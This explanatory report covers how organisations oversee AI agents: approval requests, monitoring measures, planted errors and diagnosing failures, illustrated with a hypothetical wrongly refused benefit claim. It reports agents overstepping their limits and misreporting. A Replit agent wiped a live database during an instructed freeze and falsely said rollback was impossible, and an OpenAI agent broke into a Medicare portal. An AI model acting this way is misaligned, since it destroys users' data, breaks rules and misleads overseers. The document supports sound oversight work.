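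None of this would have helped Pell. These checks flag actions that are destructive or that nobody asked for, and a refusal letter at the end of a benefit assessment is neither. To catch her case, the council would need to check the facts, such as through the rule that sends any claim with a jump in earnings to a caseworker.

Staged release can reveal mistakes that no one would spot in advance. Suppose an agent has 500 letters to send and the council releases 25, then waits a few days for complaints. If a fault affects one letter in five, the first 25 will almost certainly include some faulty ones. If it affects one in fifty, there is a 60% chance that they include none, in which case the council will send the rest. Undo also fails if nobody notices the mistake while the old version still exists, and it can't help once an outsider has read a confidential file. Salerno and colleagues recommend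 that approval screens make clear whether an action can be reversed, which would at least help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

To reduce fatigue, Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and checking anyone with a long run of approvals. Anthropic's figures suggest that limiting workload would help only modestly. If every tester had been as fresh as those early in a session, the catch rate would have risen from 13.6% to about 17%. Workload limits are worth imposing only once the request includes enough information for a rested person to find the mistake.

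### Approvals worth keeping

Although Anthropic argues against routine approvals, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers rely on), and it doesn't claim that its automated check can replace careful review there. A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets through about one in nine, which is too many for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as large payments and permanent deletions.

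Users also know best what they wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history. A short question to the user would have settled it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Such requests are rare enough to get reviewers' attention, and reviewers can answer them. When Yan's participants approved each action, they blocked 60% of those that were out of scope. They had 18 requests in plain language to review, rather than hundreds of shell commands.

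Early in a deployment, an organisation has another reason to require approval more often than the risk of each action seems to justify. It doesn't yet know the agent's error rate on its own cases, and it can learn from rejected requests which rules to write. Unless it decides in advance what will end these extra approvals, they may become permanent or be dropped because people are tired of them. A council could decide, for example, that the agent may send letters granting a claim without approval once caseworkers have checked 300 in a row against the payslips and found no mistake. Even then, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. The caseworkers would also have to open the payslips, because approving 300 letters without checking them wouldn't measure the agent's accuracy.

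## Monitoring an agent's performance

Approval requests can stop a harmful action, but they don't show an organisation how often its agent is wrong. Ruth Pell's council could approve every letter for a year without learning how many tenants it had wrongly refused. To find out, the council has to monitor the agent's work over many claims. It also has to measure how many of the agent's mistakes its caseworkers catch.

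### Steering, watching and auditing

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, divides the supervision of agents into three practices. Steering means setting the agent's limits, giving it instructions or revising its plan before it starts. Real-time monitoring means watching the agent while it works and stepping in if it goes wrong. Post-hoc auditing means checking the agent's work after it has finished. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing coding agents on routine tasks, such as analysing videos of fruit flies.

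One task showed why an audit has to cover an agent's steps as well as its result. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted range, so the scientists first counted it as a success. When they checked its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the group, which happened to move at close to the average speed. With another fly, the same shortcut could have produced a wrong answer.

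Auditing every step takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and reading their 7,230-word log to check the two city names would take about half an hour.

Watching an agent live is harder still, because the supervisor has to make sense of a log like that while it grows. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simpler check for a task in which the agent labelled each moment of a fly's step as "leg on the ground" or "leg in the air". A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted the positions of the two front legs to see whether one line rose as the other fell. If it didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

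But the plot can't reveal every mistake. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look plausible. The plot is also an odd example of real-time monitoring, since the team examined the agents' work after each run. Still, the general advice to show supervisors a few telling signs instead of everything seems right. For Pell's caseworker, a chart of monthly pay with a jump in May would have been more useful than the full trace.

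The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions when steering it. Given only the goal and the data, the agent might guess the method wrongly. But if they spelled out every step, they would be doing much of the work themselves, and a good result would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions, but long ones cost more to run. Pell's council could have told its agent to exclude arrears only if someone had thought of them beforehand, and watching and auditing are meant to catch the mistakes that nobody foresaw.

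### The shortcuts people take

In practice, few people check as thoroughly as this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, because they tended to give it small tasks that it finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Agents now take on much longer tasks, so the same habit would leave more work unobserved.

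The developers relied on four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful description of what it had done. They took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for anything that looked odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

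Any of these shortcuts would have let Pell's refusal through. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, because a developer who reads everything closely may save no time by using an agent. But the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, since the developers didn't know about the ones they missed.

### Errors that pass the checks

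A silent error is a mistake that triggers no alarm and passes the routine checks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, put such errors into a coding agent's work and tested whether 36 people with at least basic Python skills would find them. Each participant completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, contained a silent error on two, and failed visibly on two, with a comment that pointed out the fault. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass automated checks before handing in their work, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions.

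In one task, the agent wrote code to add up members' bills, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they had rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had found the error, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking whether they were sure.

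The participants weren't idle, either. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent errors, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automated checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two errors by less targeted methods. The most common failure was running checks that weren't relevant to the error. In 23 cases, people only did things like rerun an existing example or ask the agent to check its own code. In five others, they had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant. Telling supervisors to "check carefully" would probably do little about either problem, because they need to know what could go wrong with the particular piece of work.

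That may be why programming skill mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they suggest that enthusiasm about AI is a poor basis for choosing supervisors.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a silent error came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%).

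Feedback is a more promising remedy. Halfway through the study, participants saw how well their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the rise, and at least one participant began to suspect a trap.

Supervisors at work could do better or worse. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But four of their six tasks contained an error, so they had far more reason to be suspicious than someone supervising an agent that is right 98% of the time. The catch rate also varied widely by error, from 1 in 12 for code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for the missing refunds. The 39% is an average over six particular mistakes and may not apply to a council's benefit claims.

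### A better screen, and more confidence

If people miss errors because they don't know where to look, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tried this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser to find information and fill in forms.

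The first study used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is only rough. Several participants who accepted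 wrong answers explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The researchers then built an interface around the specification, linking each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot, and compared it with the original display. With the new interface, participants who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% (37 of 48 judgements) compared with 73% (35 of 48), which is no meaningful gain. However, when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

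The study had only 12 participants, so these figures are imprecise, and a larger study might find a real improvement in accuracy. The interface may have caused the rise in misplaced confidence, because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own trace, even if the trace was wrong. In the first study, a participant also believed a log entry that three items were in an online basket when the browser showed two. Supervisors should therefore check an agent's account of its work against records the agent didn't write.

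### What to measure

An organisation needs to count outcomes rather than rely on its supervisors' confidence or how busy they look. Few standards for this exist yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. One workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Six measures cover most of what matters for an agent whose recommendations people review.

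| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong recommendations, as a share of a random sample | The people who check the sample miss errors too |
| Override rate | Recommendations that reviewers reject or change, as a share of those they review | It combines corrected mistakes with new ones |
| Escalation rate | Cases the agent passes to a person, as a share of all its cases | A confidently wrong agent doesn't escalate |
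| Drift | Change in the agent's performance over time | Small samples vary by chance |
| Catch rate | Agent errors that reviewers catch, as a share of all its errors | Nobody knows the total unless someone planted the errors |
| False alarm rate | Correct recommendations that reviewers overrule, as a share of all correct ones | Someone has to establish which ones were correct |

An agent's total error rate can fall while its serious errors increase. Suppose that for every 1,000 claims, the council's agent makes 30 trivial mistakes, such as a misspelled street, and 2 wrong refusals. After an update, it makes 10 trivial mistakes and 6 wrong refusals. The total has halved, from 32 to 16, but three times as many tenants have lost money they were entitled to. The council should report errors separately by type and severity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about AI companies' use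 of AI in their own research, also proposes recording how long each defect took to find and what kind of human review the work had received. A long delay is serious because the agent may repeat the mistake on every similar case until someone finds it.

The escalation rate is informative only alongside the error rate for the cases the agent did not escalate. If the council's agent starts passing 3% of claims to caseworkers instead of 5%, it may have become more capable or only more confident. Checking a random sample of the other 97% for errors would help show which.

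Drift can come from the agent, when its developer updates the model, or from outside, when the rules or the claims change. To tell which, the council could rerun the same 100 old claims every month. If the agent gets worse on those, the agent or its tools have changed. If it does as well as before on the old claims but worse on new ones, the claims or the rules have probably changed. The council should run each old claim several times because, as Rao and colleagues note, an agent may give different results when it repeats the same task.

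The number of errors found can also rise by chance. If the agent is wrong on 2% of claims and the council checks 100 claims a month, it will find two errors a month on average, but in about one month in seven it will find four or more even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. The council should decide in advance how large a rise will make it investigate or pause the agent, because otherwise staff will be tempted to explain away each bad month.

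### How many cases to check

A random sample gives every case the same chance of selection, including the ones that looked easy and the ones nobody complained about. Suppose the council picks 300 of the agent's recommendations at random, has experienced caseworkers redo them from the original documents, and finds no errors. That doesn't prove the agent makes none. If its true error rate were 1%, each recommendation would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be

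0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. For any higher error rate, the chance would be smaller still. The council can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is that if *n* random cases contain no errors, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. To get below 0.1%, the council would need 3,000 clean cases. If it found one error in the 300, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

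This result applies only to the average across all claims. If a tenth of claimants have irregular pay, the sample will include about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% for that group. The council should draw a separate, larger sample of the claims it worries about most.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers find every error. If they found only 39%, like the programmers in the silent-error experiment, finding no errors in 300 claims would put the true error rate below about 2.5%, not 1%. Checkers should find more errors if they work from the payslips without seeing the agent's answer. But if redoing a claim takes half an hour, 300 claims take 150 hours, or about four weeks of one person's time.

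### When the override rate falls

Managers are likely to watch the override rate because the software records it automatically. If it falls from 4% in January to 2% in June, the agent may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking its recommendations. The table shows how either change could produce this drop.

| For every 1,000 claims | January | June, if the agent improved | June, if caseworkers stopped looking |
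|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Errors caseworkers correct | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct recommendations they overrule | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Agent errors they miss | 20 | 8 | 38 |

In both versions of June, 12 overrides are right and 8 are wrong, so reviewing them wouldn't show which version happened. The two versions differ in the recommendations that caseworkers approved. A target wouldn't help either. If the council required every caseworker to override at least 4% of recommendations, some would overrule correct ones to meet it.

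The council can resolve the ambiguity with planted errors, which are known mistakes put into the work under review to measure whether supervisors catch them. It might take 50 old claims that it knows were settled correctly, change the recommendation or leave out a relevant fact in each, and mix them into the caseworkers' ordinary queue over several weeks. In January the caseworkers would catch about 30 of the 50. In June they would still catch about 30 if the agent had improved, but only about 12 if they had stopped looking. Redoing a random sample of approved claims would also reveal the difference, but it would take far more work. The software must hold back the letters for the altered claims so that a missed error never reaches a tenant.

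Fifty is about the smallest useful number. Suppose the caseworkers catch 20, or 40%. The standard error of that share is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, and roughly two standard errors either side give a range of 26% to 54%. The Wilson interval, a formula that works better for small samples, gives 28% to 54%. The council would know that its caseworkers probably miss about half of such errors or more, but it couldn't tell a team that catches 35% from one that catches 45%. To halve the width of the range, it would need about 200 planted errors.

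Supervisors can also use the catch rate to estimate roughly how many errors the agent makes. If caseworkers catch 40% of planted errors and correct eight real ones, the agent probably made about 20. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the total could be from 15 to 29.

### What planted errors can't measure

All these estimates depend on planted errors being about as hard to find as real ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) stresses that such tests measure only how well people detect the kinds of error they contain. If the council planted only arithmetic mistakes, its caseworkers could catch 90% of them and still approve the refusal of every tenant with arrears.

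Omissions may be especially hard to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewing tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may miss different kinds of errors, but Pell's refusal also came from an omission. A council should include omissions among the errors it plants and report the results for them separately.

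The test must include correct cases too, because a caseworker who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan use a measure from signal detection theory, called *d′*, that combines both kinds of mistake:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. In their illustration, reviewers who catch 50% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct work have a *d′* of about 1.6. Reviewers who catch 79% and wrongly flag 20% have the same *d′*, because they are more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct work. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of a *d′* like this is about 0.25. Adding 300 more correct cases reduces it to 0.16.

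Testing can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. Participants in the silent-error experiment caught more errors once they had seen their results, and caseworkers who know that the queue contains planted errors may look harder. That is good for tenants, but the catch rate may fall if the tests stop.

### Is this workplace surveillance?

Caseworkers may reasonably object to being monitored this way. Their employer would be deceiving them with false cases and recording who was fooled, and it could use the results to discipline people for missing the agent's mistakes. Scorecards like those ProPublica described at Cigna could also push reviewers to work faster.

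The objection is strongest against software that tracks how people behave, and the evidence for such tracking is poor. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' eye movements, heart rate, breathing, typing and cursor movements. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably show who was finding the errors. Typing did differ. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the silent error, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Software that flagged staff as idle when they stopped typing might well have flagged the best reviewers. Time on task would also be a poor target. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent errors they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

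Planted errors are less intrusive because they need only the caseworker's decision, which the council already records. But there are too few of them to judge individuals fairly. If ten caseworkers each see five planted errors and all have a true catch rate of 40%, each has about an 8% chance of catching none and a 9% chance of catching four or five, so ranking them would reflect only chance. The council can avoid this by telling staff that it plants errors, publishing results only for the team, and showing each caseworker her own misses privately.

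Some employers will want individual results, and they have a good case where mistakes could kill people. Gan and Gan point out that every licensed operator of a US nuclear reactor must pass an annual operating test. This kind of open test involves no deception, but it measures how well people do when they know someone is watching, which may be much better than how they do on an ordinary day. A benefits office mostly needs to know how well its staff do on an ordinary day, and it doesn't need their names to measure that.

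Measuring how many errors caseworkers catch can also protect them. Without it, a caseworker who approves a wrong refusal can say that four minutes was too short to find the mistake, but she has no data to support her. If her team catches 20 of 50 planted errors at four minutes a claim and 35 at eight, she has evidence that the time limit is too short, and her managers will find it harder to blame her alone.

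## Finding out why an agent failed, and recovering

If Ruth Pell's council redoes 300 claims and finds three wrong refusals, it knows roughly how often its agent fails but not why. Troubleshooting an agent means finding the cause of a failure, repairing the damage and making a change to prevent the same failure from happening again. Programmers have debugged software for decades, but their methods work best on a program that does the same thing every time and stops when it breaks.

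An agent's failures are often hard to reproduce and hard to trace to their source. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can refuse a claim one day and grant the same claim the next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that small changes in the wording of a request can change the result, and that early errors compound over later steps. An ordinary program typically raises an error where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can make a bad decision, carry on to a wrong answer, and show the effects only many steps later. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, also found that failed runs often finished without any error signal.

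A caseworker also can't find out why Pell's agent ignored the arrears just by asking it, because the reasons an agent gives may not be the ones behind its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues noted.

### The procedure

1. Stop the agent and withdraw its access to whatever it was damaging.
2. Preserve the trace, the logs and the conditions of the run: the model version, the instructions, and the documents and data the agent could read.
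3. Limit the damage and undo as much of it as possible, including in other cases with the same fault.
4. Rerun the case several times in a copy of the system, where the agent can't send real letters or delete real files.
5. Find the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome.
6. Classify the cause as the instructions, missing information, a tool, the model, or coordination between agents.
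7. Fix it.
8. Test the fix on old cases and new ones.
9. Report what happened. (A full report comes last, but the first warning should go out as soon as anyone knows about the harm.)

People can start recovering from a failure before they understand it. Pell's council could act the same morning by stopping its agent from preparing refusals and giving those claims to caseworkers, while the agent continued to handle grants.

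Preserving the conditions of the run is the easiest job to forget. If the developer updates the model or the council rewrites its rulebook, nobody can repeat the original run. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites research that found complete traces and reproducible environments make it easier to identify the faulty step.

To limit the damage, the council has to look beyond Pell. It could go through every claim the agent has refused, looking for payslips with a line for arrears. It shouldn't wait for those tenants to appeal.

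### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, couldn't recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

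Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X within days that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Almost everything publicly known comes from Masad's and Lemkin's posts and Lemkin's screenshots, so the table shows what the two men reported rather than the findings of an independent investigation.

| Step | What Lemkin and Masad reported |
|---|---|
| Stop and withdraw access | The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still write to the live database |
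| Preserve the evidence | Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation |
| Undo the damage | The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback; Lemkin recovered the data with one |
| Rerun the case | Neither described a rerun |
| Find the decisive step | The agent ran a database command during the freeze, after some queries had come back empty |
| Classify the cause | An agent meant for development work could reach live data; it also lacked the right internal documentation |
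| Fix it | Replit began to separate development databases from live ones, made the agent search the documentation, and started work on a mode for planning without changing code |
| Test the fix | Masad gave no test results |
| Report | Lemkin went public; Masad promised him a refund and a postmortem |

Replit had two failures to fix, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The agent deleted the data because it had access it shouldn't have had, and separating the databases removes that access whatever the model does. Its false statement about the rollback probably came from missing information, if Masad is right about the documentation.

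In one of the screenshots, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw the empty results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model learns from what people write, and a person might write the same apology. It also doesn't identify anything an engineer could repair. The mention of empty results is more useful, since someone with the logs could check whether the queries returned nothing and, if so, why.

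Lemkin got his data back because he tested the agent's claim that the loss was permanent instead of believing it. An agent that has just caused damage is unreliable about whether the damage can be undone, so a supervisor should ask whoever runs the backups.

### Rerunning Pell's claim

Rerunning the case shows whether a failure is systematic. If the agent refuses Pell in 19 reruns out of 20, something in its instructions, information or tools is almost certainly causing the refusal. If it refuses her in two out of 20, it can do the job but not reliably, and the council might do better with an independent check than with new instructions. A few successful reruns don't show that the agent is reliable. If it fails on a claim 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five reruns will all succeed.

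Finding the decisive step is harder. The usual definition comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistake in a failed run is decisive if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct one, the earlier steps are kept unchanged, and the later steps are allowed to adjust. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest counts as the decisive step.

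The step that does the harm is usually not the one that decided on it, according to Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*. Pell's agent drafted the refusal in step 5, but that letter followed correctly from the income figure. Shah's method changes a step, reruns the agent from there many times, and measures how far the outcomes shift. In symbols, the effect of correcting step *t* is

P(right outcome | step *t* corrected) − P(right outcome | step *t* unchanged)

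The second term is necessary because a rerun can succeed by luck even when nobody has corrected anything.

Suppose the council tries this on the two steps where the arrears could have come to light, with 20 reruns for each version.

| What the council corrects | Reruns that grant Pell's claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 20 |
| Step 1: the agent also records the £330 line from the May payslip | 5 of 20 |
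| Step 3: the rulebook search also returns the paragraph on arrears | 16 of 20 |
| Both | 20 of 20 |

An agent that reads the rule usually goes back to the payslip, but one that notes the £330 and never sees the rule mostly counts it as income. The difference between 1 and 16 is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 1 and 5 easily could be. The council should therefore start with the rulebook search.

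The definition fits this result awkwardly because correcting step 1 rescues some runs and not others. Whether step 1 counts as the earliest decisive step therefore depends on which rerun the council happens to look at. Shah also offers a way to divide responsibility between steps that matter jointly. In an artificial test with two such steps, the method gave them nearly equal shares (0.44 and 0.45) and gave an irrelevant third step almost nothing. This supports the arithmetic, but a real trace has far more steps and no known correct answer to check the shares against.

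### Can software find the faulty step?

Eighty reruns are practical when an agent settles a claim in minutes, but much less so when each run takes all night. They are impossible when nobody can recreate the conditions. Researchers have therefore tested whether an AI model can find the faulty step by reading the trace.

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for finding out why agents fail, from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and step responsible for each failure, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best for identifying the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. On the longest traces, with 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

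Results have since improved a lot. On the same failures, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In 71.7% of cases its answer was within three steps of the experts' choice, which would spare a supervisor from reading most of a long trace.

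Tracing information isn't enough if an agent misuses it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that had to find which US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A piece of code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair went into the final answer. Anyone who blamed the code or the final answer would have fixed a step that worked. BLADE checks whether the receiving agent in a handoff like this one used the information faithfully. On three of its test sets, checking only the most relevant handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them, with 13–23% as many checks. A person short of time could also check only the most relevant handoffs.

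Deng and colleagues report a higher score, 80.3% of steps, on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators took successful runs, put one error into each and kept those that then failed. They therefore know what caused each failure, but these inserted errors can be unusually easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program that looked at each step alone, and it still found 95–100% of the faulty steps on two of the benchmark's systems.

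DeFA wasn't trained on the benchmark's answers, and Xu and Gao found that models without such training barely used one such giveaway, so its 80.3% may reflect real ability. But on a different benchmark, Xu and Gao's program caught 65.7% of planted errors and only 20% of natural ones. The 52.7% is probably a better guide to what a deployer would get.

Even that figure measures agreement with experts who had read the traces, which isn't the same as finding the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that researchers define a cause as something whose correction would change the outcome, but often identify one without running the correction. ReplayRCA runs it and credits the diagnosis if the corrected run succeeds. The correction that works may not be at the earliest mistake, but that is acceptable for a council that wants to stop wrongly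 refusing people. The sensible arrangement is to have software suggest two or three steps that may have caused the failure, then rerun the case with each of them corrected.

### Naming the cause

Once the council knows where the run went wrong, it has to work out what to change. Each possible cause suggests its own test.

| Cause | A test for it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Rerun with clearer instructions and nothing else changed |
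| Missing information | Supply the missing document and rerun |
| Tool | Repeat the agent's search or query by hand and compare the result with the source |
| Model | Supply everything the agent needs; if it still fails, try another model |
| Coordination between agents | Compare what one agent sent with what the next one used |

In Pell's claim, giving the agent the paragraph on arrears mostly solved the problem, which suggests that it lacked information. If a caseworker runs the same search by hand and it also misses the paragraph, the search tool is at fault, and the council should repair it before the same fault leads to a refusal under another rule. If a better-worded search finds the paragraph at once, the agent's choice of search terms is the more likely cause.

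The best-known list of agent failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They read traces from multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. In an early version, based on more than 200 traces, about 42% of failures were in specification and design, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were in verification. The final version covers more than 1,600 traces and gives similar proportions.

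In one example of a specification and design failure, ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, was asked for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day. It wrote a program with a short fixed list of words, and did so again when the request explicitly ruled that out, so better instructions alone did not fix the problem.

In one kind of misalignment between agents, one agent withholds information another needs. In one run, an agent had to log in to a phone app for a supervising agent. The phone agent never passed on the required username format, which was in the app's documentation, and the supervising agent never asked, so the login kept failing.

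In a verification failure, a check exists but tests the wrong thing. ChatDev's reviewing agents passed a chess program because the code compiled, although it didn't properly enforce the rules of chess.

These categories are hard to apply. When an agent lacks a fact, the trace may look much the same whether another agent withheld the fact, the agent ignored it, or it dropped out of the agent's memory. Three of Cemri's annotators scored 0.24 for agreement in their first round, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.88 after rewriting the definitions together. Software also classifies errors poorly. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the type of error at most 41% of the time, about half as often as it found the step where the error occurred. In MAESTRO's tests, models disagreed about the cause even when given identical inputs and definitions.

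A label can accurately describe a mistake that didn't cause the failure. Cemri and colleagues found that verification failures often appeared in successful runs as well, so a missing check in a failed run may not have affected the result. Reruns are a safer basis for a fix, while labels are more useful for counting. If 30 of the last 50 failures involve information lost between two agents, the council should redesign that handoff.

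*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) also adds failures missing from the list, which arise only when agents serve different parties and keep information from each other. If the council's agent had to get Pell's records from a payroll agent at her employer, the payroll agent might rightly refuse to disclose part of her file, but the refusal would still be a failure for the council.

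### Fixing the fault without causing another

The obvious fix for a mistake, adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, can cause other mistakes. If the council added "Exclude any pay that relates to an earlier period," the agent would get Pell's claim right. But some tenants' employers routinely pay wages a month late, and the agent might exclude those tenants' entire income and grant claims it should refuse. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites a study of 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

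The council should therefore rerun Pell's claim many times, then other claims with arrears that nobody looked at while writing the fix, and finally a few hundred ordinary claims that the agent used to get right. A caseworker should look at every ordinary claim whose outcome changes. Even if the agent gets Pell's claim right in 60 reruns out of 60, it could still fail on that claim about 5% of the time, by the rule of three from the earlier discussion of sampling.

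A fix outside the model is usually easier to trust. Replit's separation of databases is one example, and a line of code that sends any claim with arrears on a payslip to a caseworker would be another. But some faults need better instructions or a better design. When Cemri and colleagues changed how ChatDev's agents worked together, its success rate rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points, though it was still far from reliable. Those tests used models that are now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer ones. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's written guidance, and accuracy on later tasks was 6–15 points higher than with the same system without the diagnoses. Knowing which step failed evidently helps, even when the diagnosis is often wrong.

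### Whom to tell, and when

Organisations often want to understand a failure before they tell anyone. The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows the risk of waiting. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

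| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator find out | 92 |

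The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public a few days later. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised.

The longest delay was the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A faster email could not have shortened that delay. An alert when the agent first tried to reach non-public data might have, because it would have given someone a reason to stop the run before the agent turned to Medicare.

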